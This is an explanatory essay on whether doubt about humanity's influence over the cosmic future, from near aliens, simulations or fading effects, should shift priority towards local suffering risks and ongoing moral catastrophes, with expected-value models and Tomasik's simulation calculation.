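# Preventing local s-risks and moral catastrophes when influence over the cosmic future is in doubt

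## What local suffering catastrophes are, and why the far future usually comes first

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The term comes from philosophers and researchers who hold that everyone's welfare matters equally, whenever they live. Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of the case for longtermism is that if humanity's descendants spread among the stars, almost everyone who ever lives will live far from here and long after us. But some suffering catastrophes would be confined to Earth, and some very large wrongs may already be happening here. The less influence people today have over the cosmic future, the higher a priority these local problems become relative to cosmic ones.

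### The arithmetic of the far future

Longtermists usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can either save ten people for certain or fund a vaccine project with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 5,000. The sure option has an expected value of ten lives, and the vaccine project has an expected value of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. Someone who maximises expected value funds the vaccine project, even though it will probably save nobody.

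Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) applies this kind of reasoning to space. Bostrom, a philosopher, estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10^13 stars. Advanced technology might draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run about 10^38 human minds at once, and every century of delay in settling it forgoes about that many lives, or some 10^29 per second. For readers who distrust the idea of minds in computers, Bostrom also made a biological estimate. With ten billion people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom extended the count to the whole accessible universe and its future and reached the figure people tend to quote, a lower bound of 10^52 lives of ordinary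 length if minds run mainly on computers.

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do could plausibly shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth, would destroy nearly all of that value. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this reasoning, reducing existential risk also takes priority over almost everything else.

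Greaves and MacAskill (2021) generalized this idea in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argued that what matters most about our present choices is how they affect the far future, which they defined as starting about a century from now. More precisely, they claimed that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

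Their argument requires a large future and some lasting way to affect it. For size, they cite estimates from 10^14 future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of lives even if they are unlikely. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the galaxy to capacity adds 10^32 expected lives. For lasting effects, they point to persistent states, which are conditions, most clearly extinction, that the world rarely leaves once it enters them.

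Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough ceiling on the near-term good that $100 can do. For comparison, the table gives their estimates of lives saved or added per $100 of far-future work, under three assumptions about the expected number of future lives.

| Use of the money | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 (Earth only) |
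|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The last column matters most for anyone who doubts that we will settle space. If humanity stays on Earth, asteroid and pandemic work both rank below bednets. AI work still ranks far above them, but its figures rest on the authors' judgement that there is at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would avert 1% of such cases. They admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for this. The Earth-only total is less fragile than it may look, because Thornley also reaches 10^14 in *Summary*, which condenses the same paper, by a different calculation. He assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which Earth stays habitable,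 at ten billion lives a century.

Greaves and MacAskill's upper bound on the good that near-term work can do also leaves out farmed animals. They grant that work against the suffering of these animals might be more cost-effective than bednets, but set it aside to avoid comparing species. This omission matters a lot for someone whose alternative to working on the cosmic future is preventing suffering on Earth.

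### Adding up welfare, or putting suffering first

On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so a new happy life counts as much as an equal benefit to an existing person. Bostrom's conclusion is strongest on this view, because extinction destroys the value of every happy life that would have followed. It is weaker if we care only about people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom notes that sudden extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each person alive, a disaster in the same broad range as world poverty or disease, unless some people now living might survive to enjoy a settled cosmos. But strong longtermism can also rest on making future lives better, regardless of how many there are.

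Suffering-focused views give special priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group devoted to the subject, explains that these views vary in strictness. Some allow happiness to outweigh suffering, but only in much larger amounts, while others hold that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. A neighbouring position, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral. The ratio of happiness to suffering that a view requires makes a practical difference. Suppose we expect the future to hold 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who thinks ten units of happiness can balance one of suffering will be glad if humanity survives, while someone who requires a thousand will think survival makes things worse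 in expectation and will work on improving the future's quality instead.

Someone who counts suffering instead of happiness can still conclude that the far future comes first. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, breaks the usual case for working on s-risks into three beliefs: longtermism, priority for severe suffering, and the claim that averting the very worst futures is the most effective way to reduce suffering. Longtermism is also the premise behind work to prevent extinction. Baumann accepts only moderate versions of all three beliefs, and thinks s-risk work is valuable but doesn't think it is orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

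### Two definitions of s-risk

In the most quoted definition, from Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), an s-risk is a risk of suffering that is both severe and cosmic in extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) adopts a nearly identical version from Baumann and adds that futures with many happy lives also count if they contain vast severe suffering.

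A fixed threshold like this gives odd results for a very large civilisation. Bostrom estimates that the supercluster could support 10^23 biological people. Suppose one in 100 billion of them suffers terribly while the rest flourish. That is still a trillion people in misery, more than a hundred times Earth's present population, and over billions of years their suffering could vastly exceed all the suffering there has been on Earth, so this outcome qualifies as an s-risk. The same civilisation with everyone in torment also qualifies, though it is eleven orders of magnitude worse.

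Critics object that a word covering both cases gives little guidance about what to work on, because even someone who cares only about suffering should almost entirely ignore the smaller case as long as the larger one has a real chance of happening. They contrast s-risk with existential risk, which Bostrom defined by the loss of humanity's potential. Nobody calls it an existential catastrophe if we settle one fewer star system out of 10^20. Defenders answer that "existential risk" is just as clumsy from a suffering-focused standpoint, because it groups painless extinction with permanent dystopia. That seems a fair complaint about existential risk, but it doesn't fix the definition of s-risk.

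The second definition addresses the problem. The 2019 revision of Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) requires the suffering to be "significant relative to expected future suffering". It limits the comparison to "action-relevant" suffering, which the group's beginner's guide explains as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

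The new, relative definition has the awkward implication that even an enormous catastrophe on Earth might hardly count as an s-risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that our descendants fill part of the galaxy with 10^30 suffering beings, and that we have some control over whether they do. Expected future suffering then comes to 10^28 beings. A catastrophe that made 10^15 beings miserable on Earth, over a hundred thousand times today's human population, would amount to one part in ten trillion of that.

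If the fate of the galaxy lies wholly outside our control, the 10^30 beings drop out of the comparison, and the same catastrophe on Earth may become the largest one we can influence. Whether it counts as an s-risk therefore depends on how much cosmic influence we have, which people disagree about. Mild doubt about that influence would not be enough to make the local catastrophe the larger concern. If the galactic outcome were within our control but had only a one in a trillion chance of happening, its expected toll would still be a thousand times the local one.

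### What "local" means

From here on, a *local s-risk* is a risk of suffering that stays within Earth or its near surroundings but is far worse than the worst episodes in history. The comparison is with these episodes rather than the sum of all past pain, which nobody can estimate well. Under this definition, whether the term applies doesn't depend on the answer to the question under discussion. A local s-risk in this sense may or may not meet either of the two published definitions.

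The label has no settled use in the literature, but the idea is not far-fetched. Baumann notes in a footnote that vast numbers of sentient beings could exist even if civilization never leaves Earth. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of up to 10^18 lives for an Earth with digital minds, compared with roughly 10^11 humans born so far. In an example from Daniel's talk that could happen on one planet, the first artificial minds capable of suffering might be unable to communicate it in language, and people might create enormous numbers of them without meaning any harm or noticing that anything was wrong.

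### Catastrophes already under way

Local s-risks lie in the future, whereas a moral catastrophe may be happening now. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, sets three conditions for a moral catastrophe. The wrongdoing must be serious, closer to death or slavery than to insult; it must be large, with a million victims a year as a rough benchmark; and responsibility for it must be widely shared across society. In this report, the term also covers very large preventable harm, whether or not most people recognise it.

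Williams gives two arguments that we are probably living through a moral catastrophe without knowing it. One is inductive. Nearly every past society practised oppressive discrimination, launched needless wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were decent. Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. We feel just as sure of ourselves, and Williams thinks it would be naive to suppose we are the first generation to get everything right, especially when our parents' generation clearly did not.

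The other, disjunctive argument is that there are many separate ways to be badly wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 independent practices is not a catastrophe. Our confidence that none of them is should then be 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe. Williams calls the figure conservative, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, and this makes at least one error more likely than if they were independent. But if several of the 15 depend on the same question, such as which beings have moral standing, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls. In the extreme case, where either all 15 are catastrophes or none are, it is only 5%. The induction from history does not have this weakness, although Williams, who disclaims any expertise as a historian,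 offers it as an impression.

Even if both arguments succeed, we still don't know who the victims are. Williams's candidates include the treatment of pigs. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing varies with consciousness, then slaughtering 100 million pigs each year in the United States is as wrong as killing a million humans, which meets the benchmark. Another candidate is failing to secure a good future in space. So the likelihood of an unrecognised moral catastrophe is not by itself a reason to prioritise present victims over future ones. Williams recommends faster moral inquiry, along with enough spare resources and flexibility to change course once we find the mistake.

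### Two rules for reasoning about where we are

If estimates such as 10^52 lives are right, we are at the very beginning of an immense population. Our being so early may be evidence that this population will never exist, depending on how we reason from the fact of being a particular observer. There are two main rules for such reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers like you within a given world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give more credence to worlds that contain more observers like you.

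Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. You wake in one of the rooms and cannot see its number. Your credence in heads stays at 1/2 under SSA, because everyone in either world would wake to the same view. It falls to 1/11 under SIA, because tails would put ten people in your position rather than one. You then learn that you are in room 1, which was certain on heads but had only a 1 in 10 chance on tails. Your credence in heads rises to 10/11 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA, where the new evidence cancels the earlier boost to tails.

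We know roughly where we fall in the order of human births, since only about 10^11 humans came before us. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), being this early is strong evidence against a future of 10^52 lives, if everyone in that future would count as an observer like us. The self-indication assumption (SIA) can cancel this effect, but it also raises our credence in any hypothesis on which many observers share our situation, whether on other planets or in simulations of our era.

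## The argument for the shift, and how much doubt it needs

The argument for shifting priorities towards the near term is clearest in Magnus Vinding's essay *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), which asks what we should do if advanced non-human agents or probes may already be on or around Earth. Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, does not claim that they exist. But if they do, they are probably far more powerful than we are and want to stay that way. They might then control the long-term future according to plans they have mostly settled already, whatever humans do. We could still help those who are suffering now, such as pigs in crates and people with malaria.

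Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. There is some chance that people today have far less influence over the long-term future than they seem to have.
2. If so, they can expect to do much less good by working on that future.
3. The good they can do for beings in the near term is largely unchanged.
4. Effort should follow expected good.
5. So the more likely it is that our long-term influence is small, the more priority near-term work should get relative to long-term work.

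Vinding calls this a directional claim, meaning that priorities should shift somewhat towards the near term, but near-term work need not become the main priority. Vinding adds that the shift may be quite modest, because the long-term future is so large and so few people work on it.

The second premise holds only if the aliens' plans are mostly fixed. If they are watching us, our conduct is evidence about how other civilizations behave, and it might change how much conflict or cooperation they expect. Vinding even suggests that a small group of altruists could have more influence over near aliens than over humanity's descendants, since the aliens might be better informed and more willing to change their minds. Even a slight influence on a civilization with cosmic reach could matter a great deal. But it is unclear what we should encourage. Cooperation seems better unless more distant aliens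 are much worse than the near ones, in which case we might do more good by encouraging the near ones to prepare for a fight. For now, this possibility gives us little to act on beyond a reason to learn more.

Vinding's *I’m leaving the Center for Reducing Suffering to pursue independent research* (2026) restates the argument in terms of civilizations that expand through space without visible signs. Vinding tentatively concludes that local s-risks and moral catastrophes deserve "somewhat more" attention because such civilizations would reduce our expected impact. A footnote mentions two other reasons to think we overestimate our influence: we may live in a simulation, and many agents will shape any large future.

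### From "nearer" to local catastrophes

The five steps favour near-term work in general, and much of that is ordinary aid, such as malaria bednets. In 2023 Vinding concluded only that belief in near aliens could push us towards more commonsense priorities. The 2026 post names local s-risks and moral catastrophes, but does not explain why they should take priority over aid.

One explanation starts from Baumann's comparison of three futures. The best has no severe suffering, the middle has about as much as today, including in factory farms and among wild animals, and the worst has astronomical suffering. People who focus on worst cases think that avoiding the astronomical outcome matters far more than ending today's suffering, even after allowing for its lower probability. If we cannot influence astronomical outcomes, we can still keep Earth from becoming far worse and end existing suffering.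 But ordinary aid also reduces present suffering, so we need a further reason not to choose it.

Scale looks like the strongest reason for the shift, but its strength depends on which minds count. Baumann expects a future moral catastrophe to be far larger than any so far, and even one confined to Earth could be that large. A 0.1% chance that 10^15 artificial minds will suffer on Earth amounts to 10^12 expected victims, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, would count those victims too, so the argument doesn't require a suffering-focused view. But a donor who doubts that such minds could suffer, or that we can do something about it now, has a reason to go back to funding bednets.

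Severity depends much more on one's ethics. A bednet that saves a child's life gives that child decades more, most of them presumably worth living. This is a large benefit on the total view, but on a strict suffering-focused view the bednet matters mainly because it prevents illness and grief, and preventing torment is far more important. Someone who gives torment no weight beyond its intensity can still prioritize local s-risks, but only if the numbers are large enough.

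Any view that cares about doing the most good has reason to favour neglected problems. Baumann notes that very few people work on s-risks, though later generations may take up the problem, which would make it less neglected than it looks. But neglect also counts against the shift. Cosmic s-risks get less attention than most problems on Earth, so neglect can favour them over local work just as it favours local s-risks over aid.

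Agreement across moral views gives little reason to prefer preventing local s-risks to aid, because nearly everyone also approves of preventing malaria. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, virtually all views can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable, other things being equal, as long as the work is targeted and does not aim at extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that even optimists about the future may make avoiding the worst cases a top priority, so support for this work does not require a suffering-focused view. Agreement is harder to reach on moral catastrophes already under way. People who all want to stop vast wrongs may still disagree about whether meat production is one, and few people will oppose a catastrophe that most fail to recognise.

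### A simple model

How much doubt the argument needs depends on three quantities. Let K be the cosmic stake divided by the local stake. If 10^30 beings might suffer across the galaxy and 10^15 on Earth, K is 10^15. Let p be the probability that we have any cosmic influence. Let t be how tractable cosmic work is relative to local work, assuming we have that influence. If the same budget would remove either a billionth of the cosmic stake or a millionth of the local one, t is 0.001.

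Money spent on the cosmic future then does p × t × K times as much expected good as the same money spent locally, so cosmic work does more expected good when this product is greater than 1. The table shows the product for three values of t × K.

| t × K | Product at p = 0.5 | Product at p = 0.05 | Value of p at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
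| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 |

When t × K is a million, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.05 doesn't change the ranking, because cosmic work is still 50,000 times as good as local work. When t × K is 10, the same cut takes cosmic work from five times as good as local work to half as good.

Ordinary doubt does little to offset large stakes. If someone starts out certain that we have influence and becomes 90% sure that we have none, the product of p and the stakes falls only tenfold. A thousandfold drop requires 99.9% confidence that we have none. Vinding's rough estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that aliens are nearby, which assumes that nobody has seen any truly unusual craft, would lower p by just 0.1%.

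Even the modest shift that Vinding expects requires diminishing returns, or some other reason for the donor to divide the money, in addition to the five steps. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, someone who maximises expected value gives everything to the leading cause, and still does so when its lead falls from 500,000 to 50,000.

If returns diminish so that each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of good, the best split is proportional to the two causes' weights in the model. When t × K is a million, the cut in p raises the local share of a $1 billion budget from about $2,000 to about $20,000. When t × K is 10, it raises the local share from about $167 million to $667 million.

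Some funders split their money across worldviews instead of maximising expected value on a single one. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, Cook and Taylor, 2025) reports that the grantmaker Polaris Ventures was starting some small-scale animal welfare grants to diversify in this way. If a funder spends a share p of its budget on the cosmic future, it would move 45% of its budget when p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, however large K is. So the size of the shift can depend more on the rule a funder uses to divide its money than on the evidence about our influence.

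Cosmic work's lead may also be smaller than a factor of 50,000. In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*, Brian Tomasik (2014) argues that most charities differ by at most hundreds of times, and he suspects that many differ by no more than 10 to 100 times. One reason is that work on one problem has side effects on others, which can include effects on the far future.

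A lead this small is easy to reverse only if t × K is itself small. The lead can also be small because local work affects the far future as a side effect. Suppose that side effect is 1% as large as cosmic work's effect on the far future. With t × K at a million and p at 0.5, cosmic work scores 500,000 and local work scores 1 + 5,000, so the lead is just under 100. At p = 0.05 the scores are 50,000 and 501, and the lead is still just under 100, because both kinds of work have lost the same proportion of their cosmic influence. The third premise of Vinding's argument fails in this case because most of the value of near-term work came from its long-term effects and shrinks along with them.

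### What would reverse the ranking

A low t can put local work first, but a donor who maximises expected value has to be confident that t is low. Thinking that cosmic work is probably intractable is not enough. Suppose the donor is 99% sure that t × K is 10 but sees a 1% chance that it is a million. The expected value of t × K is then about 10,010, so at p = 0.05 cosmic work still has about 500 times the expected value of local work.

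Doubt can also reverse the ranking if it grows with the size of the future. This idea comes from discussions of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and promises to use otherworldly powers to save an astronomical number of people. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the more people a claim says you can affect, the less likely you should think you are to really control their fate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) explains the reasoning behind this "leverage penalty". If a universe holds N people, they cannot all have sole control over one another. For each person who truly faces such a choice, enormous numbers will face liars, pranks or hallucinations. The probability of being able to help N people is then roughly k/N, where k is a constant.

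In the model, this means replacing p with k/K. The K cancels, and the product becomes k × t. If that is below 1, local work comes first whether the cosmic stake is a million or 10^52 times the local one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the penalty, pointed out its main difficulty, which is that it can make us disbelieve in an opportunity to help a vast number of people however much evidence we have for it. With N at 10^52, the evidence would have to favour the opportunity by a factor of around 10^52/k to make it an even bet.

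The penalty is easier to accept when something in the world would produce it. Simulations could, because a larger future has more computing power to create people who wrongly believe they are at its beginning. Expansion by aliens might too. Vinding imagines one civilization whose probes study a thousand planets with life at roughly our stage. In that scenario, we have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the explorers. If a civilization that controls more space also studies more planets, our chance of being the one in control falls as the stakes rise.

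But this calculation assumes the scenario is true. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that humanity is free to shape a large future, and we have no reason to lower that figure as the future gets larger. Then p is at least 0.01, and if t × K is a million, cosmic work leads by a factor of at least 10,000. The leverage penalty reverses the ranking only if it applies to nearly every scenario in which the future is large.

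Baumann raises a similar worry about t. The more people shape the future, the smaller each one's share of influence, and this may exactly cancel the larger stakes. Baumann replies that we differ from most of those people because nearly all of them would live after us. We can influence them but not the reverse, and everything later depends on today's small population. This makes exact cancellation less plausible, though it leaves open how much of our influence would last.

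A donor could also accept all these numbers but reject the rule of maximising expected value. A donor who ignores chances below one in a million would give no weight to a project with a one in a billion chance of averting a cosmic catastrophe, however large K is. Another donor could do the opposite and act as if we had influence, on the grounds that our choices matter most if we do.

### Four meanings of reduced influence

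"We have less influence than we thought" can mean that the large future never comes, that others control it, that our effects on it fade, or that we cannot foresee whether those effects will be good or bad. These doubts have different consequences for local work.

If the large future never comes, K is small, which undercuts work to prevent extinction more than people might expect. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simple model where every century carries the same risk of extinction and every century we survive is equally good, we can expect four more centuries if the risk is 20%, and 99 if it is 1%. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century in both cases. The gain becomes enormous only if later risk falls to a very low level and stays there.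 Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises leading estimates for ignoring this background risk and for neglecting how populations change.

Early extinction would also leave less time for future catastrophes on Earth, so the prospect of it favours work on existing moral catastrophes. If humanity survives but never leaves Earth, local s-risks remain just as important.

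If others control the large future, p is small, but present victims are as easy to help as before. The case for working on local s-risks is less clear, because the probes in Vinding's scenario eventually stop younger civilizations from matching their technology. Depending on when they stepped in, they might also prevent catastrophes that need very advanced technology, such as the creation of vast numbers of suffering artificial minds. The probes have evidently not stopped factory farming. Control by others is therefore a better reason to work on present catastrophes than on the most futuristic local s-risks.

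If our effects fade, t is small for distant goals. Baumann thinks that later decisions will probably change most of what we can now affect, unless something locks it in. This is not a problem for the most immediate work. A law that keeps a hen out of a cage this year has helped her even if it is later repealed, whereas a norm meant to protect artificial minds in 2150 has to last until then. Baumann suggests aiming to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now, which would leave room for work on many local s-risks. However, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events other than existential catastrophes can also have effects on astronomical timescales. If so, many effects do not fade, and some reforms pursued for local reasons may have cosmic consequences.

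Not knowing the sign of our effects is a different problem, since p, t and K need not be small. If we cannot say whether t is positive or negative, we have no product to compare with 1. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk after concluding that we are clueless about whether work against s-risks reduces or increases expected suffering. The group's other conceptual researchers came to a similar view, but its board and remaining staff did not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that the low likelihood of s-risks makes the problem worse, but they remained convinced that the work should continue.

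Clifton moved partway towards local work, taking on animal welfare grants at Polaris Ventures, and thought this more likely to be worthwhile. But Clifton, Cook and Taylor record that Clifton was not confident that animal welfare work avoids the problem of cluelessness either. A reform that makes slaughter less painful may raise the price of meat, and so change how much land we farm and how many wild animals live and suffer there. Cluelessness favours local work only if we have some reason to give these indirect effects less weight than the pain we can see we are preventing.

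## Calculations from the possibility that we live in a simulation

The possibility that we live in a simulation is the clearest case in which doubt about our influence over the future grows with the stakes. A larger future could contain more simulated people who wrongly think they live at its start, and we might be among them.

### From Bostrom's argument to priorities

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, it aims to show that at least one of three claims is true:

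1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of highly advanced technology.
2. Posthuman civilizations hardly ever run many ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of an earlier period whose inhabitants take themselves to be living in it.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

If the first two claims are false, the third follows, because ancestor simulations might need so little computing power. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that one planet-sized computer could reproduce, in one second and with less than a millionth of its processing power, all the thoughts humans have ever had. A civilization with many such computers could simulate far more people with lives like ours than have ever lived biologically. If we can't tell which group we belong to, we should think we're probably in the larger one.

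Bostrom argues only that at least one of three claims is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a simulation. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom gives the third claim a probability of about 20%. Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues that we cannot rule out that we live in a simulation, and has elsewhere put the chance at 25% or more. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts it at only 0.1% to 1%.

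Several people saw early on that the possibility of living in a simulation might affect priorities. Pablo Stafforini remarked that if posthumans might run ancestor simulations, human extinction is much less serious than it looked. Hanson argued that if few simulations run through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than we thought, so we should care less about humanity's future and live more for today. Michael Vassar took the opposite view. Nearly everyone who believes he is Napoleon is in a mental institution, but a person with that belief should still act like Napoleon, because his actions matter a lot if he is right.

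Vassar's reply shows that a small chance of great influence can still be worth acting on, but not how small the chance is or what the alternative is worth. Tomasik tried to calculate both in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. "Future fanaticism" is his name for the belief that helping beings alive today has negligible value except through its effects on the far future.

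### Tomasik's calculation

Tomasik measures experience in units of one year of a typical human's mental life. Simpler minds count for less, so a fly might count for a hundredth of a human. He then imagines a large number, C, of civilizations that are about to settle space, and defines the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Experience that the average civilization's computers will generate in the far future |
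| E | Experience on Earth in the near term, roughly the next century or two |
| fE | Share of E that is human |
| fC | Share of the civilizations that began as biological humans on Earth |
| fN | Share of all computed experience that belongs to simulated people who think they are humans on Earth, in simulations that include most of Earth's people and animals |
| T | How much more it matters to influence a unit of future digital experience than a unit of present experience |
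| D | Discount for how much harder it is to help someone in the far future |

The first step is to count everyone who thinks they are a human on Earth before space settlement. The biological ones contribute C × fC × E × fE units of experience, and the simulated ones contribute C × N × fN. If we apply the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to this combined group, C cancels, and your probability of being biological is

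Pb = (fC × E × fE) / (N × fN + fC × E × fE).

For example, suppose there are four civilizations, one of which began on a human Earth. Together their computers generate 26 times as much experience as Earth will in the near term, and three of those 26 parts come from simulated Earths. With one real Earth and three simulated ones, Pb is 1/4.

Next, Tomasik compares the two kinds of work. Far-future work can influence N units of experience, each T times as important as a present one, with a discount of D. But he assumes that it achieves something only if we are biological, because most simulations would stop early. A simulation that contained a planet-sized computer would probably need at least a planet-sized computer to run it. So the expected impact of far-future work, L, is Pb × N × T × D. Near-term work has an impact, S, of E whether or not we are simulated, provided that the simulation runs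 for a few more decades and includes most animals. Dividing one by the other gives

L/S = Pb × N × T × D / E = (T × D × N × fC × fE) / (N × fN + fC × E × fE).

When N × fN is much larger than the other term in the denominator, we can ignore that term. N then cancels, leaving

L/S ≈ T × D × fC × fE / fN.

The size of the future, N, cancels out. Doubling N doubles what is at stake, but it also doubles the number of simulated people and so halves the chance that we are the ones who can affect the future.

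This works like the leverage penalty, except that Tomasik derives the penalty from the existence of simulated people instead of assuming it. Simulated people also help with Yudkowsky's worry that a leverage penalty could make us ignore overwhelming evidence. However strong our evidence that we live at the start of an immense future, people in an accurate simulation would see the same evidence. Yudkowsky accepted that ancestor simulations would dilute our leverage, but added that it might still be large.

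The formula becomes simpler if simulators choose planets in proportion to how common they are, so that humans feature in simulations about as often as they do among real civilizations. Then fN / (fC × fE) equals F, the share of all computed experience that goes to full simulations of planets whose inhabitants are on the verge of settling space, and the ratio becomes T × D / F.

Tomasik's rough inputs are:

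- T = 10^4. This would follow if an expected 0.01% of future experience were 10^8 times as intense as experience on Earth.
- D = 10^-3. A factor of ten reflects greater doubt about whether an action helps or harms. Tomasik might be 75% confident that an action will reduce wild-animal numbers soon, but only 53% confident about many far-future questions. Another factor of 100 allows for later generations, or the AI systems they build, overriding our choices.
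- F = 10^-6. One part in 10,000 of future experience goes to ancestor simulations of some kind, and 1% of that covers the period just before space settlement.

With these inputs, L/S is 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6, or ten million. The table shows how the ratio changes with the size of the future if T, D and F stay the same.

| Size of the future (N/E) | L/S if nobody runs simulations | Chance that we are biological | L/S with simulations |
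|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% | about 10,000 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 50% | 5 million |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.1% | about 10 million |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 1 in 10^24 | 10 million |

For the largest future, accounting for simulations reduces the far future's lead by 24 orders of magnitude, but still leaves it seven orders of magnitude ahead. Tomasik concludes that someone who simply maximises expected value should probably favour far-future work, though by much less than a future fanatic would have thought. He personally favours a mix of near-term work, far-future work and research on questions like this one.

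More simulations alone would not eliminate far-future work's lead. F cannot exceed 1, so while T × D is 10, far-future work stays at least about ten times as good as near-term work, even if every computer in the universe simulates planets like ours. Near-term work comes first only if T × D is smaller than F. For example, if future experience is no more intense than ours (T = 1), D is still 10^-3 and F is 1%, then L/S is 0.1. Tomasik can't exclude this, because he thinks F could be anywhere from nearly 1 to below 10^-15.

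The calculation also leaves out near-term work's side effects on the far future, which could narrow the lead further.

### Counting every copy

So far we have treated you as a single person who doesn't know whether you are biological or simulated. Tomasik's second version drops SSA and counts all your copies at once. A copy is anything whose high-level decision-making mirrors yours, so it makes the same decisions you do. You are then both biological and simulated, and we ask what your copies achieve together.

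Suppose that a share fy of the human experience on all the real and fully simulated Earths belongs to your copies. Only the biological copies can affect a far future, but all of them can help those around them. So

L = (fy × C × fC × E × fE) × (N × T × D), and

S = (fy × C × fC × E × fE + fy × C × N × fN) × E.

When we divide L by S, fy and C cancel and the ratio is the same as before, but for a different reason. In the bottom row of the table, the first version gives a donor a 1 in 10^24 chance of being able to affect the far future, and a gift that spares one hen a cage has its ordinary value. In the second version, the donor's biological copy certainly exists and has full leverage, but there are also 10^24 simulated copies, whose gifts spare 10^24 hens.

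Some people will reject this multiplication. Under causal decision theory, which Tomasik pairs with the first version, only the effects of your own act count, and your act doesn't cause a copy of you elsewhere to do the same. Others doubt that a thousand identical hens suffer a thousand times as much as one. If the hens don't, the value of near-term work falls by a factor of 1,000, and the value of far-future work falls as much only if the minds it would help are equally repetitive. Tomasik finds it implausible to discount identical minds in this way. Bostrom points out that an infinite universe would probably contain every possible human experience whatever we did, so on this view we could never make anyone's life better or worse. Simulations would probably also differ in small details, even where the people in them made the same choices.

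### When we don't know how many simulations there are

The two versions agree only if we know F. Suppose the future is 10^30 times as large as the present, and there is a 50% chance that F is 10^-6 and a 50% chance that nobody runs any simulations.

In the first version, we are certainly biological if there are no simulations, so Pb is at least 50%. The far future then leads by a factor of about 5 × 10^30, and the possibility of simulations only halves that lead. In the second version, the impact of near-term work still has a 50% chance of being multiplied by 10^24, so the far future leads by a factor of about 20 million.

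Tomasik acknowledges that the usual defence of far-future work might succeed if you consider yourself only one of your copies. If you count them all, even a modest probability of simulations shrinks the advantage of far-future work over near-term work. With a 1% chance that F is 10^-6, far-future work is a billion times as good, and with a 0.01% chance it is 100 billion times as good; both figures are far below 10^31.

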